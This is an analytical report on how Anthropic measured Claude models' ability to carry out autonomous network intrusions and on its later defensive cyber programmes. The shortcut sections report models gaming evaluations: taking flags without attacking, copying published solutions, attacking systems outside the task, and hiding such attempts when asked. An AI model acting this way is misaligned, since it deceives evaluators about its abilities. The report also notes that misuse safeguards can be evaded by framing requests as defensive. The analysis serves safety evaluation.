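In Incalmo, the language model does only the planning. It chooses among five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for useful information, and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out each task with known techniques.

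Three services help with the rest. One records what the attack has revealed about the network, so the model can look up details. Another works out possible routes to a target, and the third keeps a stable connection to the machines already taken over. The model decides, for example, which machine to attack next, but doesn't have to write the exploit.

### How much difference the harness made

The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They designed ten by hand, including a replica of the Equifax network and one inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. A program generated the other 30. Claude Sonnet 4 had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network, with and without the harness. A "critical asset" was a data file to steal or an important machine to take over.

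| Result for Claude Sonnet 4 | With the harness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least one critical asset | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| Did so in all five trials | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Took at least half the assets, over all trials | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Took every asset, over all trials | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Successful attacks with the harness took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

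The harness mattered more than the choice of model. On the ten hand-built networks, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each succeeded on six to nine. With the harness, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, emptied every database on the Equifax-style range, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 got one file there without it.

Singer and colleagues also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. In another trial, on three networks, they had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the tasks as well as plan them, and it failed on all three. When the model carried out only one kind of task and conventional programs did the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on which kind it carried out.

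So these models could often plan an intrusion well enough but couldn't carry it out. Their planning had weaknesses too. The three networks where Incalmo failed all required a second scan from inside, and the models did not seem to account for the fact that a network can look different from there. Sometimes the model also stopped after taking one asset, although the harness could have provided routes to more.

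A harness score is a poor way to rank models, because if a small model does nearly as well as a large one, the test is mostly measuring the toolkit.

### Why the February success did not count as a danger

With the harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had five attempts at each of Anthropic's three ranges. It took all the target data at least once on two of them, in networks of up to 48 machines. It had failed all four small challenges, where it had no harness. On the ranges, it tended to lose points by declaring the job finished after taking only part of the data.

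Anthropic called the result a "foreshadowing" of what models might soon do in attack and defence. It did not consider the result an indicator of immediate harm, because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and the harness had handled the low-level work and did not yet work outside these scenarios. In a June 2025 post about an earlier version of the Incalmo study, Anthropic said the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks.

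The point about the harness was the strongest of the three, but it weakened over the year. The version of the study with 40 networks included 30 that a program had generated, and the harness still succeeded on nearly all of them. This doesn't prove the harness would work on a real company's network, because the same team built both the harness and the networks and used only known kinds of weakness. But Singer and colleagues published their code and designed it so others could add tools. A capable programmer could therefore extend the harness and let a language model do the planning.

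In the May card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better on these ranges but gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether it completed the one that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on the ranges, though the 40-network study provides some of the missing evidence.

### Sonnet 4.5 with a plain command line

Anthropic dropped the harness for Sonnet 4.5 because its models had become more capable, and gave the model only a command line on a Kali Linux machine. The model now had to plan and carry out the attack, which made the test a much better measure of what it could do alone.

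Anthropic used three measures from the Incalmo study. Let C be the set of critical assets on a range and Gₜ the set that the model takes in trial t. The measures are then:

- Asset acquisition: whether Gₜ contains at least one asset in any of the five trials.
- Comprehensiveness: the share of assets taken across all trials, or |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G₅| / |C|.
- Reliability: the number of trials, out of five, in which Gₜ contains at least one asset.

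Suppose a range has ten databases. A model copies the first database in one trial, the second and third in another, and nothing in the other three trials. It has acquired an asset, its comprehensiveness is 30%, and its reliability is two out of five. Because comprehensiveness combines the trials, a model could score 100% without ever copying all ten databases in a single trial.

The standard for success had also dropped. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to extract all the target data to pass a range. In September, Sonnet 4.5 needed only one asset, though it had far less help. Anthropic compared the new standard to the way people judge a human red team, a group that attacks a client's network to find its weak points.

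At least one Claude model took an asset on four of the nine ranges, and no model took any on the other five. On the first four, Sonnet 4.5 equalled or beat the earlier models on almost every measure and consistently did better than Sonnet 4. Its clearest advance was on the "Dumbbell" ranges, where no earlier model had taken an asset. These have 30 machines, half of them web servers and half databases, and each web server holds the login details for a different database. Anthropic published the scores for individual ranges only as charts.

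### Did the five failures show a "critical gap"?

Anthropic argued that the five failures pointed to a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out a mostly autonomous attack from start to finish, and that this gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm.

The case for the first claim is good. The conditions were lenient, since the model needed only one asset in five tries and nobody was trying to stop it. Red teamers who worked with the model also thought it couldn't conduct advanced or mostly autonomous operations. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that the model could not make "meaningful progress" on these five ranges without the toolkit. That is stronger evidence than scores of zero alone, because it rules out a series of near misses.

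The zeros alone would not be enough to show that the model can't break into a network. A model that succeeds 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five trials in a row. Across all five ranges, 25 straight failures suggest an average success rate below about 11%, and a rate just under that would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic allowed thirty attempts on its small network challenges, so rare successes were easier to miss in the five trials on each range. A short test with a bare command line also seems especially likely to miss some of the untapped ability Anthropic warned about in the same card.

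The second claim, about catastrophic harm, is harder to defend. The gap applies to a model working alone, but attackers can give it tools and step in when it gets stuck. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was only partly automated. With the harness, much weaker models had succeeded on nearly all of the hand-built networks. The failures are therefore weak evidence of what a competent group could do with Sonnet 4.5 as one part of its operation.

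Attackers can also often choose their targets. A ransomware gang can try hundreds of small firms and give up on any that resist, so a tool that worked on four networks out of nine would be very useful to it. A group that wants to shut down a particular power company can't switch targets. So the five failures are more reassuring about attacks on specific, important targets than about a large rise in small attacks, which was also among Anthropic's threat models.

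It was unclear how long the gap would last. Anthropic thought the key lesson was that models could quickly become less dependent on specialised harnesses.

### The Equifax-style range

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded in two of five trials on the range modelled on the Equifax breach, using only a command line and standard tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed under the same conditions. It searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and stopped before finding the target network.

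With the toolkit, however, Sonnet 3.5 took the files from all 48 databases. Anthropic concluded that the older model could plan such an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out, and gave up too easily when something went wrong. Sonnet 4.5 had made up much of that shortfall on this network. In the run Anthropic chose to display, the newer model took files from at least two databases.

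Two successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to about 85%. But they show that the model could complete the chain without a harness or a human operator, which no Claude model had done in the February tests.

The Equifax attackers used the same flaw in 2017, and people have written about it extensively since, so a language model could easily have learned about it in training. Sonnet 4.5 recognised it at once and reproduced an existing exploit. The model's training data may also have described the range itself, because the first version of the Incalmo paper appeared in January 2025, about six months before that data ended. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could break into a network whose weaknesses nobody had described.

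Many real intrusions use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, as the Equifax breach did. Anthropic warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the resulting damage could shrink "from months to hours". If so, a company that takes two months to install a security update would be in much more danger, even if models never found a new flaw.

The larger limitation is that none of these networks had active defenders. Singer and colleagues left detection and blocking out of their study, and Anthropic listed the same caveat for its Equifax test. A model that scans every machine and tries many useless commands might do well on a cyber range but could set off alarms on a monitored network long before it reached any data.

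How much the lack of defenders matters depends on the victim. Equifax had rules for spotting stolen data as it left the network, but nobody was actively monitoring them. An undefended range may be a reasonable stand-in for a poorly run network but a bad one for a bank with a full-time security team. Anthropic didn't test Claude against any defenders, so its results don't show how well defended a network would have to be for Claude to start failing.

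### Opus 4.5 and later models

The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 adds little. Anthropic gave the network score only in a chart, and the caption refers to six challenges while the text describes four. The card also repeats the claim that a Claude model had solved a network challenge unassisted for the first time, although Opus 4 had done so six months earlier. Anthropic may have carried the sentence over from the May card.

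In this card, Anthropic still named the ranges as a key indicator of catastrophic risk but reported no results from them. Its strongest model of 2025 therefore had no published score on what Anthropic had called its most realistic tests of autonomous attack.

By April 2026, Claude could complete a much longer attack. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts.

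## Can the scores be compared from one card to the next?

Most of the scores can't be compared from one card to the next. Anthropic changed the challenges, the number of attempts and the difficulty labels between its 2025 cards, so a difference between two published scores may come from the test as much as from the model. The fairest comparisons come from tests where Anthropic reran an older model alongside a newer one. It did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, and the improvement was too large to be due to chance.

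### What changed between the cards

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Claude 4, May | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges in the main set | 36 | 58 | 23 |
| Did the category scores include Cybench? | No | Yes | No |
| Attempts behind each main score | 30 (5 on cyber ranges) | 30 | 1 |
| Cybench challenges used | 34 | 39 | 37 |
| Human time for a SOLVE Easy challenge | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours | Not given |
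| Human time for a SOLVE Medium challenge | 3 to 5 hours | 1.5 to 4 hours | Not given |

These changes can make a better model look worse. Excluding the cyber ranges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 33 challenges in February (45%), and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25 of 58 in May (43%). Yet when Irregular gave both models the same website to break into, Sonnet 4 sometimes succeeded and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Sonnet 4's percentage was lower largely because Anthropic had added 14 Hard challenges, and the model solved only two of them. Without those 14, it solved 23 of 44 (52%).

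The mix of skills also changed, with pwn falling from 39% of the challenges to 16% and cryptography rising from 12% to 38%. As many as 39 of the 54 challenges in the four main categories may have come from Cybench, so the May scores depended much more on public material.

The SOLVE bands kept their names and score ranges, but the estimated human times for them became shorter. A model that solved every Easy challenge would seem capable of nearly three hours of human work by February's estimates, but only an hour and a half by May's. Anthropic did not explain the change. In May it warned that the times were "very rough" and described one person working alone, not the fastest team in a competition.

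The same Cybench challenge could have had different difficulty labels in the May and September cards. In May, Anthropic put these challenges into categories that it divided into SOLVE bands. In September, it used separate ratings based on how long the first human team took, with Easy meaning under 21 minutes.

### Two scores for the same model

In February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 15 of 34 Cybench challenges at least once, or 44%. In October, it reported 35.9% for the same model, though the model had not become worse at hacking. The October test allowed ten attempts at each challenge, while the February one probably allowed thirty, as most of the February tests did. The October test also had 37 challenges instead of 34. If these were the original 34 plus three that the model failed, the February score would drop to 41%. Fewer attempts or changes to the testing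 software could explain the rest of the drop.

Only the 35.9% score can be fairly compared with Sonnet 4.5's 76.5%, because both models had ten attempts at the same 37 challenges. The improvement on that basis is about 41 percentage points. Using the February score instead would give an improvement of 32 points.

Other pairings are more misleading. With thirty attempts each, Claude Opus 4 scored 56% on Cybench in May and Sonnet 4.5 scored over 80% four months later, on nearly the same set of challenges. Comparing Opus 4's score with the 60% that Sonnet 4.5 scored in one attempt would make it seem that Claude had hardly improved.

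The three challenges that Anthropic could not run matter less. Sonnet 4.5's ten-attempt score on the full benchmark would have been about 71% if it had failed all three and about 78% if it had solved them all.

### How much could be chance?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 Easy challenges in February, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11. If we treat those 23 challenges as a random sample of the Easy challenges Anthropic might have used, the 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 37% to 74% for the newer model and 29% to 67% for the older one. These ranges overlap so much that two extra solves are only weak evidence that the newer model is better.

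If both models took the same challenges, comparing them challenge by challenge is a more sensitive test. Suppose the newer model solved everything the older one did, plus two more Easy challenges and two more Medium ones. If the models were equally good, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four differences favoured the newer one. That is mild evidence of progress, and it would be weaker if the newer model had also failed some challenges that the older one solved.

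The change on Cybench is much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 13 of the 37 challenges in the re-run, and Sonnet 4.5 solved about 28. The 95% intervals, roughly 22% to 51% and 60% to 87%, don't overlap.

CyberGym gives more precise scores because it has 1,507 tasks. Wang and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks, none of which had more than 200 tasks, as too small to give stable results. Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score of 28.9% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, or somewhat more if flaws from the same project tend to be equally hard. The rise to 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore too large to be due to chance.

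Small samples also weaken the reassuring results. September's 23 private challenges covered four levels of difficulty, so each level had fewer than six on average. A model that failed all six of six Expert challenges might still solve as many as 39% of all such challenges. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score at that level is good evidence about the challenges it tried, but much weaker evidence about Expert challenges in general.

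### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation can change a score as much as a new model does. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 triggered 7.7% of the flaws in CyberGym without its "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before it acts, and 22.0% with it. The mode helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, so a comparison of the two models would depend heavily on whether it was on.

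The supporting software, often called scaffolding, also affects models differently. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tried several designs with the two strongest models in their *Cybench* study. With a more flexible terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard design, while GPT-4o did worse.

Token limits probably lowered Sonnet 4's score in CyberGym's original tests, where the developers capped its output at 2,048 tokens and its work at 100 steps. Anthropic set much looser limits and got a higher score.

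Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, which were not trained to refuse harmful requests. But it did not publish their cyber scores beside those of the released models, so readers can't check how much refusals affected the scores.

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests were missing some of the models' ability, possibly a "sizable overhang". It also found that models several generations old produced impressive results when it ran the tests many times. Some of the apparent progress from card to card may therefore come from better testing. Re-testing the models under equal conditions largely avoids this problem.

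The overhang is a bigger problem for Anthropic's safety verdicts. In February, Anthropic said its challenges provide "meaningful lower bounds" on cyber skill. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, if it is high enough, but it can't show that a model is safe. A model's failure is still evidence of safety, especially when the testers have tried hard to make it succeed.

### Flags without an attack

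Shortcuts push scores in the other direction. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a flag by searching the file system, it had first failed to connect to the program it was meant to attack. It built its own copy to practise on, then guessed that the real program was running on its own machine and searched there for the flag. After finding it, the model kept trying to make its exploit work, failed, and submitted the flag anyway.

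Repeated attempts give a model more chances to find a shortcut. If a model finds a shortcut in 3% of its attempts, it has about a 60% chance of finding it at least once in thirty. Shortcuts are therefore more likely to inflate a pass@30 score than a pass@1 score, which is another reason not to compare May's results with September's.

More recent models often look for shortcuts. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model the institute checked, including Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal these attempts. AISI believes that no successful cheating affected its published results, because staff read the transcripts by hand. In February 2025, however, Anthropic reported reading only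 some of the transcripts of successful pwn attempts.

Estimates of how often shortcuts succeed vary widely. In November 2025, CAISI, the American government's successor to US AISI, published a search of its old test logs. It found that two OpenAI models had solved Cybench challenges by looking up answers online, but it found no such case for Opus 4 or the earlier Claude models it checked. CAISI estimated that models had cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. On a separate benchmark of known software flaws, it found that Opus 4 had sometimes taken a shortcut, producing the required effect on a server without exploiting the intended flaw.

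*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The researchers studied 1,056 flags that six models recovered from four public benchmarks, and checked each run's record for an attack that could have produced the flag.

| How the model got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
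| Neither | 16.2% |

The last group made up 31.0% of the flags from Cybench, the highest share of any benchmark. Across all four benchmarks, most of the flags in this group (151) were exposed where the model could read them, and 17 involved memory or an outside source.

The two studies measured different things. CAISI counted confirmed cheating as a share of all runs, including failed ones, while Milner and colleagues counted flags with no visible attack as a share of successful runs. The second method is stricter but relies on AI judges. Security researchers who rechecked a sample mostly agreed with the judges.

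The 31.0% figure may also be too high to apply to Anthropic's tests. The models in the study typically recovered flags in only 36% of their Cybench runs, although the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had averaged 90% in Anthropic's own tests. Milner and colleagues capped spending at $3 per attempt. A model that can't attack its target has little to try except shortcuts, and in at least one Cybench run the model could not reach its target and found a published solution instead.

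The 31% figure is still useful for testing the comparison. If 31% of Sonnet 4.5's 28 Cybench solves were shortcuts and all 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were genuine, Sonnet 4.5 would still lead by 19 to 13, though a lead that small could be partly luck.

### Did Claude already know the answers?

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the risk that models had seen Cybench's solutions in training by choosing challenges from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Nearly half came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for most of the models they tested. This no longer helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ran to November 2024, when the whole benchmark was already public. Sonnet 4.5's data ran eight months longer, which gave people more time to post solutions online, and the re-run on Cybench can't correct for this.

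*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tried to measure the effect by entering AI systems in live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The systems, one of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in an older public benchmark. The gap is consistent with memorisation, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told two other models not to use any prior knowledge of a challenge. The models' combined successes on the public benchmark fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence too, because the drop is small enough to be chance and the instruction may have kept the models from using legitimate knowledge.

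Their evidence on looking up answers is much stronger. When the researchers gave one system web search, its score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and they found 71 attempts to copy a flag or follow a published solution. In one case, the system installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Anthropic did not say in the cyber sections of its three cards whether Claude could reach the internet during the challenges, so readers can't tell how far this risk applied.

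*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that developers should treat a benchmark as a system that needs defending, because a capable model may attack its weak points and because its contents go stale. Private challenges reduce both risks, but they also need to resemble real intrusions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the separate stages of an attack but completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks without human help.

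## Why did Anthropic come to present cyber skill as help for defenders?

Anthropic began to present Claude's cyber skill as help for defenders in September 2025. It believed the skill had become useful for real security work, and it had already caught attackers using Claude. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be better at finding and fixing software flaws, though it had much stronger evidence that the model could find flaws than fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a far more capable model from the public and gave it to selected defenders. That decision is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that more skill favours defence.

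### How the purpose changed

In the earlier 2025 cards, Anthropic reported hacking scores as part of its testing for the Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside tests on biological weapons and automated AI research. The Sonnet 4.5 card has a separate chapter on cyber, where Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly interested in these skills as a route to a "defense-dominant" future, in which defenders use the most advanced models to secure their systems.

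Anthropic had recognised since 2024 that defenders might benefit from AI, and with Sonnet 4.5 it began training for that use. According to the accompanying blog post, a small research team improved the model's ability to find and patch flaws in code and to do basic penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. The team avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as work on advanced exploitation or malware.

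Neither document separates the effect of this training from that of better coding and reasoning. To separate the two, Anthropic would have had to test a version of the model without the training. Readers therefore can't tell how much the training helped, or whether it also made the model better at exploiting flaws.

The tests changed less than the stated purpose did. CyberGym and Cybench, the two public benchmarks in the chapter, still tested work closer to an attacker's than a defender's. The only clearly defensive tasks were sorting and patching flaws, and the card has no overall score for either.

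### Anthropic's reasons

For several years, Anthropic found its models too weak to be much use in advanced security work, but it saw this change in 2025. That summer, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, built systems around language models, including Claude, that searched millions of lines of code for flaws to patch. Besides flaws planted for the competition, the teams found real ones that nobody had known about, and they patched some of these.

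Anthropic had also caught people using Claude for extortion and espionage. It argued that defenders should not leave the advantages of AI to attackers. It planned to keep detecting and disrupting attackers, but thought that giving defenders better tools would scale better. In the card, it added that defensive tests would improve its understanding of the risks, and that the speed of progress made the work more urgent.

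These are good reasons to build tools for defenders, but weaker reasons to train a publicly available model in cyber skills, because attackers can use that model too. The DARPA teams also got their results before Sonnet 4.5 existed, using models whose cyber skill Anthropic described as a byproduct of general progress.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since security teams buy access to its models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the company promoted the model as both harder to abuse and easier to use for security work. That interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

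### Could Sonnet 4.5 do defensive work?

Anthropic called its evidence on triage (sorting possible flaws by how serious they are) and patching anecdotal. It estimated that a person would need between 1.5 and 10 days to triage the 197 crashes from Sonnet 4.5's CyberGym runs.

The testers had the model develop its own method for the job and improve it over about 30 rounds in roughly three hours. The model picked out six strong candidates. Anthropic judged the final method much better than the model's first attempts and the testers' first manual attempts. When the model had to assess all 197 crashes at once, it took shortcuts and did worse.

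The estimate for manual work is 12 to 80 hours, assuming eight-hour days, so the model was roughly 4 to 27 times faster. That speed is useful only if the sorting is accurate, and Anthropic did not report how many of the six candidates were serious flaws, or how many serious flaws the model missed among the other 191 crashes. A missed flaw could be dangerous, because a security team would probably stop investigating that crash.

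The blog post has one figure for patching. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 flaws from CyberGym, with a description of each and information about the crash, and asked it to write fixes. Claude then compared each patch with the one human developers had written and judged 15% of the patches equivalent.

The true success rate could be higher, because a patch that differs from the human one may still fix the flaw. It could be lower if Claude graded its own patches too generously. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found those patches functionally identical to the human ones, but they chose the sample from the highest-scoring patches, where mistakes were least likely.

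In one case described in the card, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a small program containing the old and new versions of a faulty function, then ran nine tests on the fix, which passed them all. This is good practice, but the model also wrote the tests, so it could have overlooked the same problem in both the fix and the tests.

Anthropic's announcement included praise from its partners. HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws for other companies, said Sonnet 4.5 had cut the average time its software agents took to process a new report by 44% and improved their accuracy by 25%. A senior scientist at the security firm CrowdStrike said Claude showed "strong promise" for inventing attack scenarios that help the firm study attackers. Anthropic did not explain there how HackerOne had measured its figures.

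### The dual-use problem

Anthropic conceded in the card that a model that gets better at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, whatever its developer intended. The same is true of other defensive work. Triage that helps a defender choose which six crashes to fix first also helps an attacker choose which six to try to exploit. Penetration testing uses much the same techniques as a real intrusion and differs mainly in having the owner's permission. Even a patch can help an attacker, because it reveals a flaw that remains in every copy nobody has updated.

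Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how, in summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate cyberattacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders can use such a system to rehearse an attack, change their defences and run it again. But carrying out attacks faster would be just as valuable to a real attacker.

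Anthropic's decision to avoid training Claude in exploitation and malware probably helped a little, but it could not stop those skills from improving along with Claude's coding. Patching is the most clearly defensive of the three skills Anthropic chose, and it had the weakest results.

### How Anthropic tried to keep attackers out

Anthropic could not teach Claude cyber skills that were useful only for defense, so it also relied on the model to refuse harmful requests. In one test, it gave the model 150 malicious coding requests without extra safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse two, for a safety score of 98.7%. Sonnet 4 had failed to refuse about 16, for a score of 89.3%.

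A second test used Claude Code. Some requests were openly malicious, such as asking for ransomware. Others sounded harmless but involved files containing malicious code. A third group involved similar files for a defensive purpose, such as writing a report on malware, and Claude was supposed to help with those.

| Result | Sonnet 4, no extra measures | Sonnet 4.5, no extra measures | Sonnet 4, with measures | Sonnet 4.5, with measures |
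|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused openly malicious requests | 80.0% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Refused requests with hidden malicious code | 77.0% | 52.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Completed defensive requests | 54.3% | 87.0% | 79.3% | 91.6% |

Without extra measures, Sonnet 4.5 was much more helpful to defenders than Sonnet 4 but also much more likely to work on hidden malicious code. Anthropic largely fixed the malicious code problem by giving Claude Code instructions on telling defensive work from malicious work and a reminder to check for malicious code whenever the model read a file. These additions made the model safer and more useful, so the two goals don't always conflict.

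The results are weaker evidence about a careful attacker. Anthropic built the two additions into Claude Code, so someone who ran the model through other software might not face them. An intruder could also make a request look defensive by pretending to own some ordinary code and asking Claude to look for flaws in it. The third group of requests rewarded the model for accepting such work.

Anthropic also monitored use of its models and acted against accounts that broke its rules. It used summaries of an organisation's overall activity, because a suspicious pattern may not be visible in a single request. This works best against large automated campaigns and is less likely to catch someone who needs help with only one flaw. It can only detect an attack after the attacker has started using the model.

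### Project Glasswing

By October 2025, Claude Code could run automated security reviews. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes. It also decided that one of its new models, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced that companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike would use Mythos Preview to secure important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

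In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, the company began offering the benefits of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Security could have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but could not ask it to write an exploit.

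In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals less restricted versions of other Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on the publicly available models block most cyber work. Approved users face fewer blocks, and how many depends on which of three tiers they qualify for.

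Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Claude Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each. The table combines results and descriptions from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

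| Level of access | Examples of permitted work | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own source code | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Analysing malware, investigating incidents | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Testing power grids and other high-risk systems | No safeguards in the test | 67.6% |

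The blocks clearly worked on this test, but a complete attack is probably the easiest kind of misuse to recognise. A search for flaws in source code is harder to judge, because an attacker's request can look exactly like a defender's. People could still use the public models to look for flaws in code they owned, so Anthropic had to judge whether the code was really theirs.

### Does more skill favour defence?

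Defenders have some advantages. They can search source code that attackers can't see, and they know how their own systems fit together. They can also fix a flaw, which stops every attacker from using it once people install the update. Mozilla is the best example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update from May reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

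Access to source code matters less for open-source software, which anyone can read. Getting a better model first matters more there. Attackers who later use a similar model will probably find many of the same flaws, and defenders who have already fixed them will have removed the easiest targets.

Attackers need only one usable flaw, so defenders can do very good work and still leave a way in. If a program has 50 flaws and its developers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, they have only about an 8% chance of fixing them all. The remaining flaws may be hard to find, though, and one flaw may not be enough to reach anything valuable.

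Slow patching is a bigger problem. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the total at 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds, or about 6%. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that some patches go unannounced. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

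Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. They confirmed only 62.4% as serious, though most of the others were real flaws. The model's mistakes added to the work, because someone had to check each report before a maintainer could know which flaws to fix first.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence for this in the post. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but withholding them made its claims difficult to check.

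Later figures did not settle the dispute. In October, Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and that its own open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches and that the figures came from only 33 organisations. That is about seven patches for every hundred flaws, although one patch may fix several flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

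VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less favourable. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities.

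Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, but this is probably too low, since a month earlier Anthropic had described only about 5,500 of its open-source findings as verified. Using that number, the rate would be about 4%. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells information about vulnerabilities. Even so, both sides' figures suggest that developers were finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* likewise thought that faster discovery helped but that fixing flaws remained the bottleneck.

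### What the restriction implies

Anthropic was unwilling to give Mythos Preview to everyone, which suggests that more cyber skill does not always favour defence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

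Anthropic's actions support the narrower claim that more cyber skill can favour defenders if they get it before attackers do and have time to fix what they find. This is consistent with its release of Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model that was still unreliable at advanced attacks. But Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, so it had not said how capable a model would have to be before a general release favoured attackers.

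The head start may also be short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Attackers could then more easily find any flaw still unpatched, so finding flaws may do little for defenders unless they also fix them in time.

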